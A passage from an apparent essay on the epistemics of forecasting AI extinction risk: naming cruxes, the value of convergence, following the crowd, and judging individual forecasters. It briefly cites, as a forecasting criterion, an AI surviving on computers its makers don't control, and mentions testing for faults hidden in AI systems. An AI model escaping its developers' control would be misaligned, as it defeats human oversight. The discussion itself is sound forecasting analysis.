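James, another skeptic, was more open about this and listed in advance why a "yes" might not worry him. For example, the AI might barely have the three abilities, or people might respond by strengthening their safeguards. Kahneman found that people invent explanations like these within minutes of an unwelcome result. Because James gave his beforehand, his opponents could ask for a stricter question, such as one requiring the AI to survive on computers that its makers don't control.

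So the rejoinder is effective against the weak version of the norm, which only requires people to name something that would change their mind. It is less effective against a version that also requires a date, a judge both sides accept, and a forecast for each possible answer. Under that version, anyone can see that Blake has committed himself to almost nothing on this question, and can ask whether he has a better question to offer.

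### Is agreement the right goal?

The argument against the norm depends on treating convergence as the sign of success. But if the right forecast was 0.1%, the best outcome would have been for the concerned group to come all the way down while the skeptics stayed where they were, and the reverse if it was 25%. In either case, meeting in the middle would have made one group's forecasts worse.

Suppose four people put the chance of some event at 1%, 3%, 5% and 11%, and each then moves halfway toward the group's average of 5%. Their new forecasts are 3%, 4%, 5% and 8%. If we score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, the four will do better on average than before, whether or not the event happens, though some of them may do worse.

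But the group's average is still 5%. Nobody has contributed any information, and an onlooker could have averaged the original forecasts without asking the four to talk. If the right answer was 1%, the person who knew it has also abandoned a correct forecast. Discussion is useful when it improves the average or shows people why they differ. In 2023, the average of all 22 forecasts fell from about 14.5% to 12.1%, and nobody yet knows whether that was an improvement.

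Agreement can be a bad sign, as it was when pairs of AI models settled on the same wrong answer in the double crux experiment. Persistent disagreement suggests that at least one side is missing something or reasoning badly, but it doesn't show which.

### When to follow the crowd

In 2023, one skeptic lowered their forecast, then doubled it after seeing that most people's forecasts were higher. On a measure of convergence, the doubling counts as progress, even though the skeptic hadn't learned anything new about AI.

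Following the crowd is often sensible. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the simple average of all forecasts in a tournament he ran did about as well as a participant at the 95th percentile. Most participants would have done better to submit that average than their own forecasts. Averaging works when people have different information and make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out.

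It works less well if everyone relies on the same few sources, or if people have already adjusted their forecasts to match one another. Someone who joins such a crowd may think that twenty people agree when only two or three have examined the question.

Another defect of the 2023 crowd was that its makeup reflected the design of the study. The median of all 22 final forecasts was 2.2%, in the gap between the two groups, because the Institute had recruited eleven people from each side. With twice as many skeptics, the median would have been a skeptic's forecast. Moving toward a crowd makes sense only if its makeup reflects something about the question.

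Alexander knew at least ten superforecasters who were very concerned about AI, so skilled forecasters seemed to fall into two camps on the subject. He asked how often taking the median still works when a question divides forecasters like that, and he didn't have an answer. The tournament can't answer this either, because people could check its questions soon afterward.

The skeptic may still have had good reason to raise their forecast. If even the other skeptics, many of them with excellent records, gave higher forecasts, that was some evidence that the skeptic had missed a consideration. It would have been conformity if the skeptic only wanted to stand out less. To tell the difference, one can ask whether they would have halved their forecast if most people's had been lower, and whether they would have changed it if nobody else could see it.

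### Judging individuals

Dave said he would accept Carol's claim about testing if researchers showed that they could find faults hidden in AI systems. If nobody has run the experiment yet, Dave has done nothing wrong by keeping his forecast the same, and changing it just to seem agreeable would make it less informative. He would deserve criticism if the results came out and he didn't read them, or if he kept adding conditions as the experiment drew near.

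The skeptic who doubled a forecast has a weaker defense, because other people may count the new number as a separate opinion. A forecaster can use other people's forecasts without misleading anyone by saying how much they changed the number, as in "0.1% on my own reasoning, 0.2% after seeing the others." Someone who changes a forecast for no reason and claims to have been persuaded deserves more criticism than Dave, even if the new forecast turns out to be more accurate than his.

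Erin, who weighs ten modest considerations, can't honestly name a single crux. Lewis would say this is normal for a careful person, and it would be unfair to treat it as evasion. But Erin can still say what combination of findings would move her. By her own numbers, reversing her view on any two of the seven considerations that point to disaster would take her from 94% to even odds. If she refuses to say even that, others can fairly complain, because they can't tell whether evidence affects her view at all.

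Bob's case is the most serious. He said that his estimate would fall from 40% to below 1% if the economic boom hadn't come by the end of 2030. If there is no boom and he stays at 40%, we should first ask whether he learned something else in the meantime. That evidence would have to be strong. To get from about 0.7% back to 40%, he would need evidence more than 90 times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that isn't.

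He might instead admit that he had misjudged how much the boom mattered to him. Several participants in the 2023 exercise seem to have made the same kind of honest mistake, and the right response would be to trust his conditional forecasts less. If he offers neither explanation, he deserves the criticism that people sometimes direct at Dave, because he asked for a particular piece of evidence and ignored it when he got it.
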